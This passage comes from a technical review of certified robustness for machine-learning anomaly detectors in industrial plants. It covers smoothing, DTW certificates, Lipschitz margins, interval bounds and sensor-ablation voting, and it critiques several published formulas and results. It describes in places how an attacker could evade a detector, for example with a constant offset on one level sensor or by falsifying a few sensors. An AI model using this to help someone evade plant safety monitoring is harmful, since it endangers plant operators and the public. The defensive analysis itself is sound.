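Δᵢ = max(Uᵢ − xᵢ, xᵢ − Lᵢ)

and the total slack is R = √(Σ Δᵢ²). If r is no larger than R, an altered window can leave the l2 ball while staying inside the envelope, and x gets no certificate. If r is larger, the altered window has to leave the envelope somewhere. The proof puts the whole excess on the step with the largest slack, M, and arrives at

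e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

For r = 1.2 and a slack of 0.1 at each of 50 steps, R is 0.71 and the formula gives 0.87.

The triangle inequality leads to a smaller number. Let h be the series inside the envelope that is closest to x′. Then

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − h‖ + ‖h − x′‖ ≤ R + LB(x, x′) ≤ R + DTW(x, x′)

so every window with a DTW distance below r − R lies inside the l2 ball. Lemire uses the same kind of step to limit the error of the Keogh bound. In the example, r − R is 0.49, a little over half of the printed radius.

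### A counterexample to the printed radius

The two radii differ because DTW has two definitions. Some papers sum the unsquared differences along the path. The attacker then does best by concentrating the excess on one step, and the printed formula is correct. With the root of summed squares, as defined above, the attacker does better by spreading the excess over all steps in proportion to their slack, and only the radius r − R is valid.

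The paper's wording supports both readings. Its proof describes the Keogh bound as a sum of deviations, but its extension to other norms treats the main result as the case with squared differences.

A hand calculation, which is not from Liu and colleagues, shows how the formula fails for squared differences. Take a 50-step series that alternates between 0 and 1, and another that alternates between 1.1 and −0.1. They differ by 1.1 at every step, so their l2 distance is 1.1 · √50 = 7.78. Shifting one series by a single step leaves 49 pairs that differ by 0.1 and two end pairs that differ by 1.1, so the DTW distance is at most

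√(49 · 0.01 + 2 · 1.21) = 1.71

Suppose smoothing has certified the first series up to r = 7.77, just short of the second. Every step has a slack of 1, so R is √50, or 7.07, and the printed formula gives a DTW radius of 2.37. That radius would include the second series, which smoothing has not certified. The radius r − R, which is 0.70, correctly excludes it. If DTW is instead the plain sum of differences, the two series are at least 5 apart, so the printed formula's radius excludes the second series too and there is no contradiction.

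A builder can use r − R in either case, because the plain sum is never smaller than the square root of the sum of squares. The correction shrinks the radii but does not change which windows get a certificate, since both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R.

The paper's formula for other norms has a more serious error. In place of R, it uses the radius of the largest ball around x that fits inside the envelope. That radius is zero whenever some channel is constant for a few steps, and the formula then returns the original radius r unchanged. The late pump report is a counterexample under either form of DTW. Its DTW distance is zero, so any positive DTW radius would have to cover it, but its l2 size of 2 puts it well outside a ball of radius 1.23.

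### Certified radii on eight datasets

Besides COUTA and TimesNet, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSVDD, which, like COUTA, is a one-class model. The table gives the mean certified DTW radius at a noise level of 0.5 and, in brackets, the share of test windows that got any certificate.

| Dataset | Channels | COUTA | TimesNet | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 25 | 0.037 (51%) | 0.039 (51%) | 0.052 (54%) |
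| MSL (spacecraft) | 55 | 0.057 (56%) | 0.056 (62%) | 0.123 (74%) |
| SMD (servers) | 25 | 0.083 (78%) | 0.032 (57%) | 0.255 (94%) |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN (space weather) | 38 | 0.022 (15%) | 0.013 (11%) | 0.227 (71%) |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | 29 | 0.232 (99.9%) | 0.028 (52%) | 0.105 (92%) |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 9 | 0.070 (95%) | 0.120 (99%) | 0.189 (99%) |
| UCR-1 | 1 | 0.177 (69%) | 0.011 (25%) | 0.351 (75%) |
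| UCR-2 | 1 | 0.022 (39%) | 0.036 (52%) | 0.033 (46%) |

The paper highlights DeepSVDD on the water data, where 99.46% of windows have a certificate and smoothing leaves F1 at 0.51. But only 1.05% of the time steps in that test set are anomalous, so the 0.54% of windows without a certificate could include about half of the anomalous windows, which are the ones that matter for evasion. The mean radius of 0.189 is also small, allowing a change of 0.027 per reading when spread evenly over one channel's 50 steps.

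Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results on SMAP and NIPS-TS-SWAN to many channels and high variance. The number of channels can't be the main reason, because MSL has more channels than either and better results, while UCR-2 has one channel and worse results than MSL. Movement within the window is a more likely cause, since it creates slack. The detector also matters, because on NIPS-TS-SWAN the slack is the same for all three detectors, yet DeepSVDD gets certificates for 71% of windows and TimesNet for 11%.

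More noise generally raises the radii. For COUTA on SMAP, the mean radius grows from 0.007 at a noise level of 0.1 to 0.202 at a level of 2. The paper also reports a certified F1 for evasion, which counts a detected anomaly only if its radius is at least the attacker's budget. On SMAP with a noise level of 1, this score is about 0.5 for a budget of 0.2, compared with an ordinary F1 of 0.961.

Longer windows make certification harder, because slack accumulates over more steps. COUTA's results on SMD show this, and also that a wider warping window, which adds slack too, lowers the share of certified windows:

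| Steps in window | F1, no smoothing | F1, smoothed | Certified, w = 2 | Certified, w = 4 | Certified, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.671 | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| 50 | 0.675 | 0.624 | 82.8% | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| 100 | 0.656 | 0.447 | 79.7% | 71.5% | 63.3% |
| 200 | 0.681 | 0.440 | 48.5% | 41.1% | 33.3% |

As the window gets longer, the smoothed detector, which has the guarantee, gets steadily worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that longer windows generally improve detection, but that is roughly true only of the detector without smoothing.

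### Radii above the sampling ceiling

Some of the largest radii in the paper are too large for the stated number of noisy copies. A DTW radius from this method cannot exceed the l2 radius it is derived from. With 1,000 copies, noise of 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the l2 radius is at most 1.23. For DeepSVDD, the paper lists maximum radii of 2.24 on NIPS-TS-SWAN, 2.32 on SMD and 2.35 on MSL.

A radius of 2.35 is 4.7 times the noise level, so certifying it at 99.9% confidence would take about five million copies, all of them agreeing. Using the observed share directly, with no allowance for sampling error, would still take around 750,000. The same problem occurs at a noise level of 0.1, where the ceiling is 0.25 but COUTA's largest radius on the water data is 0.47.

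The paper gives 1,000 copies as the default for all experiments, and its result tables list no other number. Either some runs used far more copies, or the calculation lets the radius grow past what the sample supports. The latter could happen if a search keeps using the lowest sampled score after the required rank has dropped below the first. According to the paper, the code is in the supplemental material, and checking it should settle the question. Until then, the mean radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees.

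### Detection under a DTW attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a method that Belkhouja and colleagues designed for classifiers. The attack picks a random warping path, then uses gradient descent to lower both a loss that is small when the model gives the wrong answer and the difference between the original and altered series along that path. The difference along any path is at least the DTW distance, so an attack that keeps it within the budget also keeps the DTW distance within the budget and doesn't need to recompute DTW at every step. Different random paths lead to different altered series.

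The budget was a DTW distance of 1. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, l2 smoothing | Attack, DTW method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

Point adjustment inflates the scores in every column. The claimed improvement of "up to 18.7%" is the difference of 0.187 between the last two scores for UCR-1.

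The DTW method does best on all four datasets, but this doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that guarantees should use DTW. The method converts an l2 radius into a DTW radius after the detector has made its decision, so the conversion cannot change that decision. Changing the window length w alters the radii but leaves F1 exactly the same, which confirms this. The better scores must come from another difference between the two smoothed detectors, such as the use of a median or the denoising step.

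The attack also lies outside the guarantee, because COUTA's largest certified radius on these four datasets at a noise level of 0.5 is 0.534, about half the attacker's budget. The scores therefore measure resistance to one particular attack. They also vary between experiments. On MSL, the smoothed detector scored 0.784 under attack in one table but 0.706 without an attack in another, a gap about as large as its lead over l2 smoothing on SMD.

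### One pump switch in a plant window

Plant data contain many channels that jump between two values, and these are the worst case for the envelope. Take the pump that starts in the middle of the window, with w = 4. At the four steps before the start and the four steps after it, the envelope runs from 0 to 1, so each has a slack of 1. The total slack is

R = √8 = 2.83

This is far above the ceiling of 1.23, so the window gets no DTW certificate, even if every other channel is constant and all 1,000 noisy copies agree. Reducing the warping window to a single step reduces the slack only to √2, or 1.41, which is still above the ceiling. Raising the ceiling past 2.83 with 1,000 copies would require a noise level above 1.15, which is more than the difference between on and off. At a noise level of 0.5, it would take about 900 million copies.

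A tighter lower bound than Keogh's would help only a little. Keogh's envelope ignores the order of events, so it allows a pump that flickers on and off during those eight steps, even though that signal has a nonzero DTW distance. A tighter bound could exclude the flickering, but it would still have to allow the four-step delay, which has a DTW distance of zero and an l2 size of 2. Any method that starts from an l2 ball therefore needs a radius of at least 2 to certify this window.

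It is also unclear whether a plant detector should tolerate every stretch that DTW allows. The tank detector, for example, has residual a − b − c and a threshold of 1. Over five steps the reported level is 0, 2, 4, 4, 4, the reported net inflow is 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, and every residual is zero. Repeating the second report and dropping the last one gives levels of 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and inflows of 0, 2, 2, 2, 0. The DTW distance between the two records is zero. But at the third step of the new record, two units of water flow in and the level stays the same, so the residual is −2 and the detector raises an alarm. The alarm is correct because the record is physically impossible. A detector with any positive DTW radius on the original window could not raise an alarm on the new record.

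A delay that affects all channels equally is less of a problem than the l2 distance suggests, because a detector that scores a sliding window receives the same windows a few seconds later. But delays between channels, such as when one controller's data arrive late, change the windows, and DTW does not compensate for them.

For small delays of this kind, a builder can check every case. In a plant with six controllers, one of which may be up to four steps early or late, each window has 6 × 8 + 1 = 49 versions. An offline test can score all of them from the recorded data and report whether the detector's decision changes. The result is exact for these delays and requires neither noise nor an envelope.

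## Limiting how fast the score can change

The certificates for noise and for time shifts both require the detector to score many noisy copies of each window. A builder can avoid this by limiting how fast the score changes as the readings change. The limit is the score's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of windows x and x′. A change δ can then move the score by at most L‖δ‖, so the decision stays the same as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the certified margin:

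margin = |s(x) − τ| / L

In the tank detector, the score |a − b − c| changes by at most √3 per unit of l2 size. The anomalous window scores 4 and the threshold is 1, so its margin is (4 − 1)/√3, or 1.73. This is exactly the size of the smallest change that evades detection, and computing it takes one evaluation of the score. Smoothing with 100,000 copies certified only about 1.65. If size is measured in l-infinity instead, the score can change by up to 3 per unit, so the margin is 1.

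The margin is exact here because the tank's score is equally steep everywhere. A neural network is steeper in some places than in others, and L must be at least as large as its steepest slope. Builders usually get an upper bound on L by multiplying the constants of the layers. For a linear layer, with size measured by the l2 norm, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. Five layers that each stretch vectors by up to a factor of 3 give a bound of 243, which makes the margin tiny.

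The true slopes can also be large. Béthune, Novello and colleagues trained an ordinary network on five two-dimensional toy datasets and found maximum slopes between 27 and 1,421 (*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, 2023). A useful margin therefore requires training that keeps the network's Lipschitz constant small.

### The square root of the reconstruction error

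Squared reconstruction error has no Lipschitz constant over all possible windows, because its gradient, (2/n)(I − J)ᵀd, grows without limit as the residuals d grow. For the tank, the squared residual has a slope of 13.9 at a residual of 4 and 139 at a residual of 40.

Taking the square root solves this without changing any decision, as long as the builder also takes the square root of the threshold. Suppose the autoencoder f has a constant L. By the triangle inequality, the unsquared error ‖x − f(x)‖ changes by at most

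‖x − x′‖ + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) · ‖x − x′‖

so its constant is at most 1 + L. Take a detector with 82 channels, L = 1, a threshold of 0.01 on the mean squared error and an anomaly that scores 0.04. The unsquared error is √(82 · 0.04) = 1.81 and its threshold is 0.91, which gives a margin of 0.90/2 = 0.45.

An autoencoder that reproduces normal windows well must keep its outputs for two different normal windows about as far apart as the windows themselves, so L cannot be much smaller than 1. The bound of 1 + L can still be too high. For example, a linear autoencoder that projects each window onto the main directions of the normal data has L = 1, which gives a bound of 2, but the length of its residual changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the window. Its true margin is therefore twice what the bound gives.

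The Lipschitz constant of a CUSUM score grows with the number of steps T it covers, because a change of 1/√T to each of T residuals has an l2 size of 1 but can change the sum by √T. A lasting anomaly raises the sum faster, in proportion to T, so its margin still grows with time.

### Distance from the normal data as a score

Béthune and colleagues' method learns a score that is the signed distance to the edge of the region of normal data. For anomaly detection, the sign is chosen so that the score is positive outside the region and negative inside. A point's distance to the edge cannot change faster than the point moves, so the score's Lipschitz constant is 1. With a threshold of zero, the score is itself the certified margin, so a point scoring 1.73 needs an l2 change of at least 1.73 to evade detection.

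If the tank's normal region contains all windows with a residual between −1 and 1, the signed distance is (|r| − 1)/√3. The distance is 1.73 for the anomalous window and −0.58 for a residual of zero, the same numbers as before.

To learn such a score from data, the method restricts the network so that its constant cannot exceed 1. Every square weight matrix is orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect a vector but not change its length. The activation function, GroupSort, also preserves length because it only sorts the values within small groups, for example turning (3, −1) into (−1, 3). The more common ReLU sets negative values to zero, which loses part of the signal at every layer and tends to make the score too flat. The certificate would still be valid, but the margins would shrink.

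Training needs both normal windows and artificial anomalies. The loss, which combines a hinge term with a distance from optimal transport theory and has the name hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein, is

- for a normal window: s + λ · max(0, m + s)
- for an artificial anomaly: −s + λ · max(0, m − s)

The plain s terms push the two groups of scores apart. Since the slope cannot exceed 1, the loss is lowest when the score rises by one unit per unit of distance. The hinge terms, with weight λ, penalise scores on the wrong side of zero or within m of it. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best possible network outputs the signed distance, shifted by m, if the artificial anomalies fill the space around the normal region except for a gap of 2m.

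To generate the anomalies, the method starts from random points in a large box, ten standard deviations wide in each direction for tabular data. Most of these points are too far away to show where the edge is, so it moves each one towards the network's current edge:

z ← z − (η/T) · (s(z) − m) · ∇s(z)/‖∇s(z)‖²

It repeats this step T times, with T = 4 for tabular data. The fraction η is random for each point, which spreads the anomalies out along the way. The network then trains on these anomalies, and the process starts again. DROCC instead searches outwards from normal windows. Starting from random points helps with plant data, because a random combination of readings will rarely satisfy relations such as the water balance. But the method still treats legitimate operating modes as anomalies if they are missing from the training data.

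### Certified AUROC and the cost of the constraint

AUROC is another name for the AUC, which compares each anomaly with each normal example. In each pair, an attacker with a budget of ε can lower the anomaly's score and raise the normal example's score by at most ε each. The certified AUROC is therefore the share of pairs in which the anomaly scores higher by more than 2ε. Computing it requires only the ordinary scores, with no attacks or noisy copies. The formula in the paper shifts the scores in the wrong direction, which would make the AUROC rise with ε, but the published values correctly fall.

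If a plant only needs to guard against evasion, a gap of ε is enough, so an AUROC certified at ε = 0.14 also holds at ε = 0.28.

Béthune and colleagues trained one detector per class on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They compared it with DeepSVDD under a projected-gradient attack. The table gives mean AUROC in percent:

| l2 size | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, DeepSVDD attacked | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, DeepSVDD attacked |
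|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
| 0.06 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 89.7 | 48.8 | 58.2 | 46.5 |
| 0.14 | 78.4 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 38.4 | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| 0.28 | 57.5 | 89.8 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 53.9 | 9.2 |

On unaltered MNIST images, the detector's AUROC was 95.5, slightly above DeepSVDD's 94.8. On CIFAR-10 it was 57.4, compared with 64.8 for both DeepSVDD and a one-class support vector machine. The detector resists attacks on CIFAR-10 much better than DeepSVDD, but it does little better than chance on that dataset even without an attack.

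The certified values are far below the attacked ones at larger sizes, partly because convolutional layers are hard to make orthogonal. Béthune and colleagues report that the average slope on images rarely exceeds 0.3, while the certificate has to be computed with a slope of 1. Dense layers, which are enough for many plant detectors, do not have this problem.

Tabular data are closer to plant readings. On 19 datasets with between 3 and 400 features, the method had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods. The best, isolation forest, averaged 4.5. The method's AUROC was 99.1 on one dataset with nine features, close to the best published 99.6, but only 51.0 on one with 64 features, where another method reached 87.5. These figures are somewhat favourable because Béthune and colleagues report the best of four values of m for each dataset, and choosing that value requires labelled anomalies.

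The comparisons are with very different methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the constraint. They do suggest caution with long windows, since a one-minute SWaT window has almost as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image. Scoring short windows, or residuals from a simple process model, would keep the dimension low. If residuals are scored, their Lipschitz constant multiplies the network's, as √3 would for the tank.

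### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes bounds for one window and one l-infinity size ε, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to hold everywhere. IBP starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each reading x and works out an interval for every value in the network, layer by layer. The upper end of a linear layer's output combines the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. If the whole interval for the final score is above the threshold, the alarm is certain to stay on.

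A two-layer network can compute the tank's score. The first layer has two units, max(0, r) and max(0, −r), and the second adds them.

| | Anomalous window, ε = 0.5 | Quiet window, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual r | 2.5 to 5.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| First unit | 2.5 to 5.5 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Score according to IBP | 2.5 to 5.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| True range of the score | 2.5 to 5.5 | 0 to 0.75 |

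IBP certifies the alarm but not the quiet window, because its upper bound on the quiet window's score is 1.5, above the threshold of 1. The bound is loose because IBP bounds the two units separately, although they can never both be positive. IBP certifies the quiet window only for changes of up to 0.17 per reading, half the true limit of 0.33.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that these errors accumulate from layer to layer. A layer that rotates two values by 45 degrees widens their intervals by a factor of √2, even though the true set of values stays the same size. After ten such layers, the intervals are 32 times too wide. Orthogonal layers, which are ideal for certified margins, can therefore make IBP's bounds very loose.

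This problem is much worse in recurrent networks because they apply the same layer at every time step. With the same rotation and a window of 50 steps, the intervals would become 33 million times too wide. A network that damps its internal state at each step widens the intervals less. An LSTM also multiplies values together, and the interval for a product has to allow for both factors being extreme at once.

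Training can keep the intervals narrow. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) trains image classifiers to have low confidence in unfamiliar images, so low confidence signals an anomaly. IBP gives an upper bound on confidence over all changes of size ε, and training lowers this bound for a large collection of outlier images. The resulting guaranteed AUC covers only changes to outliers, which correspond to evasion.

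The results depended on how different the outliers were from the normal data. For photographs of house numbers and ε = 0.03, the guaranteed AUC was between 97.3 and 99.8 on four kinds of outliers, and the classifier's accuracy of 96.3% was slightly above the 95.5% of ordinary training. CIFAR-10 was harder. With images from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset as outliers and ε = 0.01, the results were:

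| Training | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | AUC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers without bounds | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Bounds on the easiest 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| Bounds on all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the fall from 92.4 to 70.0 to training outliers that showed the same things as the normal images. The follow-up paper *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) trains a separate certified network to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In a plant, this network could serve as the detector.

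### Features with different units

A single radius for all channels suits plant data as badly as a single perturbation limit does in adversarial training. Researchers who study network intrusion detectors have the same problem with features such as packet sizes and delays. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, address it with randomized smoothing that uses a different noise level wᵢ for each feature. If R is the radius for standard normal noise, their linear method certifies every change with

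√( Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ) < R

Smoothing with a separate noise level for each feature is equivalent to dividing each feature by its noise level and then applying ordinary smoothing. Someone building a detector can scale its channels the same way to get a certified margin. An optimiser chooses the noise levels so that the noisy copies of the input come close to the decision boundary.

The method gives a radius wᵢR for each feature, but the radius applies only if the other features stay the same. If all 100 features change in proportion to their radii, each may change by only a tenth of its radius.

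One of the detectors in the tests, Kitsune, resembles many plant detectors. It consists of several autoencoders that train on normal traffic, and it uses reconstruction error as its score. Wang and colleagues also tested CROWN-IBP and α-CROWN, which follow linear bounds through the network and are usually tighter than plain IBP. The radii are averages over features and records:

| Method | Mean radius, Mirai data | Mean radius, SSDP flood data | Time for 1,000 Mirai records |
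|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.20 | 0.78 | 13 s |
| BARS, linear | 0.34 | 1.03 | 14 s |
| BARS, general | 0.42 | 1.31 | 20 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.28 | 0.51 | 194 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.30 | 0.56 | 14,122 s |

The times overstate how long CROWN-IBP would take in a plant. They cover 100 sizes of change, so checking one fixed size takes about 2 milliseconds per record, which is faster than BARS. The mean radius can also be misleading, because a feature that barely affects the detector's score can have a very large radius and raise the average.

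The general version of BARS, which allows noise of other shapes, has a more serious problem in that its theorem does not cover a deployed detector. The theorem compares the detector on the original record with one that adds different noise to the altered record, and this noise depends on the attacker's change. A deployed detector does not know that change and keeps adding the same noise.

A hand calculation, not from Wang and colleagues, shows that this matters. Suppose a detector with one feature raises an alarm unless the value is between 9 and 11, and the noise is the cube of a standard normal variable. At a value of zero, 99.4% of the noisy copies raise an alarm, and the general formula gives a radius of 16.2. Yet at a value of 10, 68% of the copies raise no alarm, so a change of 10, which is within that radius, evades the detector. The linear version does not have this flaw, and its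 radii are still larger than those of ordinary smoothing.

Wang and colleagues also do not certify records that Kitsune flags as anomalous, because they assume these are far from the boundary. Their Kitsune results therefore concern false alarms, not evasion. The assumption looks unsafe for plants, since Jia and colleagues hid many SWaT attacks with changes of 1% per sensor.

Increasing the number of autoencoders in Kitsune from two to 32 reduced the mean radius from 4.55 to 0.46, with the F1 score held near 0.98. A builder who compares only F1 scores would miss this difference. But the radius covers only normal records, so a configuration with a higher threshold can have a larger radius and still be easier to evade.

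*Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) extends this approach. Like BARS, MARS gives each feature its own radius, but it uses additional information about the smoothed classifier to enlarge the certified region, and it covers several measures of size. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* applies formal verification tools to intrusion detectors, partly to make them work better across datasets.

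None of these scalings makes a pump's on/off state behave like a continuous reading. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) deals with a similar mixture of continuous and discrete changes in network traffic, where an attacker can delay packets by any amount but can only insert whole dummy packets. Its certificates cover both kinds of change together.

A plant detector with certified margins can handle the mixture of sensor readings and actuator states by checking each case. Zizzo and colleagues' detector monitored 14 pumps and valves. If an attacker can falsify the state of at most one of them throughout the window, there are 15 possible versions of the window, including the original. For each version, the builder computes the margin for changes to the sensor readings. If all 15 versions raise an alarm, the smallest margin holds whichever actuator the attacker falsifies, if any.

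### Certified margins compared with smoothing

Smoothing also produces a score with a limited slope. If p is the share of noisy copies that raise an alarm, Cohen and colleagues' bound implies that the score σ · Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1 per unit of l2 change in the input. The score is zero when exactly half the copies raise an alarm, so its distance from zero is the smoothed detector's certified margin. Smoothing limits the slope by averaging over noise, while Béthune and colleagues limit it through the network's weights.

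| | Certified margin | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per certificate | 1 | 1,000 or more |
| Chance that the radius is too large | None, if the constant is correct | For example 0.1% per window |
| Existing detector | Usually needs retraining with a restricted architecture | Works unchanged, though often poorly under noise |
| Upper limit on the radius | Distance of the score from the threshold, divided by L | 2.46 times the noise level with 1,000 copies |
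| Main loss of detection | The score may be too simple | Noise may hide the anomaly |

Needing only one evaluation is a major advantage for a detector that must score a window every second on an industrial computer. Retraining also takes little compute, since Béthune and colleagues' network for tabular data has 792,000 parameters and they trained their models on an older graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Smoothing is the easier choice for a large or recurrent detector that the builder cannot replace.

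A certified margin is only as reliable as the Lipschitz constant used to compute it. The iterative algorithm that makes the weight matrices orthogonal is approximate, so a builder should compute the most each trained matrix can stretch a vector and multiply these factors to bound the constant. If each of five layers stretches vectors by a factor of up to 1.01, the constant is at most about 1.05 and the margins shrink by about 5%. Rescaling the channels before the first layer also affects the constant. Dividing a reading by 0.1 can make the score change up to ten times as fast per original unit.

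## What a certified radius means for sensors and for the plant

An l2 radius is one budget that the attacker can spread over every reading in a window. Adding the same offset to m channels for T steps makes a change whose l2 size is the offset times √(mT), so a radius R covers offsets of up to

R / √(mT)

With noise of 0.5 and 1,000 copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 1.23. The table converts this radius for a window of 50 steps. Its last column assumes a tank whose level normally moves between 0.5 m and 0.8 m, so one normalised unit is 0.3 m.

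| Channels with a constant offset | Largest offset covered | In tank level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 5.2 cm |
| 4 | 0.09 | 2.6 cm |
| 9 | 0.06 | 1.7 cm |
| 82 | 0.02 | 0.6 cm |

A guarantee against a 5 cm error on one level sensor is useful, but if the attacker can write to every channel, the same radius covers only a few millimetres on each. The attacker can also concentrate the error in a few readings. The radius covers one reading that is wrong by the sensor's full range, but two such readings have a combined size of 1.41, which exceeds the radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover a pump whose state is misreported for two time steps.

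### An attacker who controls a few sensors

Someone who controls a sensor has little reason to keep the changes small. In Erba and colleagues' tests, changing the readings of four of 82 sensors cut recall to 0.12. With each sensor's range scaled to 1, moving four sensors by their full range for 50 steps is a change with an l2 norm of √200, or about 14.1. Certifying that radius with 1,000 noisy copies of the input would require noise with a standard deviation nearly six times a sensor's full range, which would hide any anomaly.

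A certificate against this attacker must hold for changes of any size to a limited number of sensors. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed one for image classifiers. Their method classifies the same image many times, each time keeping k randomly chosen pixels and blanking out the rest, and returns the majority class. In a plant, a sensor's whole record over the window can take the place of a pixel, so a sensor counts once however many of its readings are false.

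Suppose the attacker controls ρ of the d sensors. A vote that includes none of them has the same input before and after the attack, so its result cannot change. The share of votes that include at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors from d. In the worst case, all of these votes switch from "alarm" to "no alarm". If a share p of the votes raised an alarm before the attack, at least p − Δ still do so afterwards, and the alarm is certain to survive if

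p − Δ > ½

For four controlled sensors out of 82, the condition gives:

| Sensors per vote | Votes that include a controlled sensor | Share of votes the alarm needs | Votes that include two given sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 54.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 72.6% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 84.2% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 47.6% | 97.6% | 2.0% |
| 13 | 50.6% | impossible | 2.3% |

With 13 sensors per vote, more than half of the votes include a sensor the attacker controls, so even a unanimous alarm can't be certified. As in smoothing, the builder usually estimates p from a random sample of votes and uses a lower confidence bound.

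### The cost of looking at a few sensors at a time

The last column of the table shows why this defence suits images better than plants. The tank detector from the earlier sections compares a level sensor with a flow meter, so a vote can detect a broken water balance only if it includes both. With five sensors per vote, only 0.3% of votes include both, but the alarm requires 72.6%. Real balances often involve an outflow sensor as well, and even fewer votes include all three.

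Even an obvious anomaly is outvoted if it shows on only one sensor, because that sensor appears in just 6% of the votes at k = 5 and 15% at k = 12. To reach the required share, about 20 of the 82 sensors would each have to look abnormal on their own. A fault in one tank usually lacks this redundancy, unlike a handwritten digit, whose shape is spread over many pixels.

Levine and Feizi's results show the same trade-off in a milder form. On MNIST (784 pixels per image), accuracy was 32% with five pixels per vote and 97% with 45. With 45, the median image was certified against changes to any eight pixels, and the attack they tried had to change a median of 31. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate covered seven pixels, and the defence reduced accuracy from 93% to 78%. Eight pixels are about 1% of an MNIST image, whereas four sensors are 5% of an 82-sensor plant, so a guarantee covering four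 sensors has to be considerably stronger.

The detector must be able to tell a blank from a real value, so a blank can't be represented by a single zero, which in a pump's channel would mean "off". In their experiments, Levine and Feizi feed each value s to the network as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a blank as (0, 0). They also train the network on inputs with blanks.

A plant detector could raise an alarm on only a few votes instead of a majority, because the share of alarm votes falls by at most Δ under any decision rule. In the extreme case, each sensor has its own small detector and any one of them can raise the alarm. An anomaly visible on five sensors separately then still raises an alarm when an attacker controls four. The same holds for fixed groups of sensors that follow physical relations, such as the level and flows of one tank. If the groups have no sensors in common, an attacker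 with four sensors can interfere with at most four groups, so an anomaly that breaks the relations in five groups still raises an alarm.

This arrangement keeps the relations that random selection loses, and it needs no sampling. Its drawback is false alarms. If 82 detectors each raised a false alarm on 0.5% of normal windows, independently of each other, about a third of all normal windows would trigger an alarm. An attacker who controls a single sensor could also cause a false alarm at will.

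### How many false sensors a known plant can tolerate

Control theorists have studied the same attacker with a model of the plant in place of a learned detector. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked how many sensors can send arbitrary values before it becomes impossible to work out the plant's true state. Their plant is linear, free of noise and exactly known:

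x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, y contains the p sensor readings, and e is the attacker's change, which can be nonzero only on a fixed, unknown set of at most q sensors.

Recovery fails when two different states can explain the same readings. If the true state and another state lead to different readings on only 2q sensors, the attacker can falsify q of those to match the other state. The readings then fit either state, with a different set of q sensors being false in each case. The true state is therefore recoverable exactly when any two states differ, at some time in the record, on more than 2q sensors. This requires q to be less than p/2. With three level sensors on one tank, a single false sensor can be identified because the other two agree, but when only two sensors disagree, there is no way to tell which is wrong.

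Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for almost all pairs of matrices A and C, the state of a plant with p sensors can be recovered when up to ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ of them are false, which is the maximum possible. For a plant with 82 sensors, that is 40. Randomized ablation has the same limit, because both methods need a majority of sensors to be uncompromised. With one sensor per vote, a unanimous alarm still stands if an attacker controls 40 sensors, but not 41.

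"Almost all" refers to matrices without special structure, but plants have a lot of structure. Most sensors measure one piece of equipment and hardly respond to the rest. The tank detector is an extreme case. A constant offset on its level sensor leaves the residual unchanged, so an attacker can evade the detector by falsifying that one sensor. Finding the true limit for a particular plant can require checking every subset of sensors, and 82 sensors have about 5 × 10²⁴ subsets.

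A detector also does not need to recover the state. It can raise an alarm when the readings fit no possible state, and tampered readings will fit none if any two states differ on more than q sensors, whereas recovery requires more than 2q. Noise weakens both limits because small contradictions then look like ordinary measurement error.

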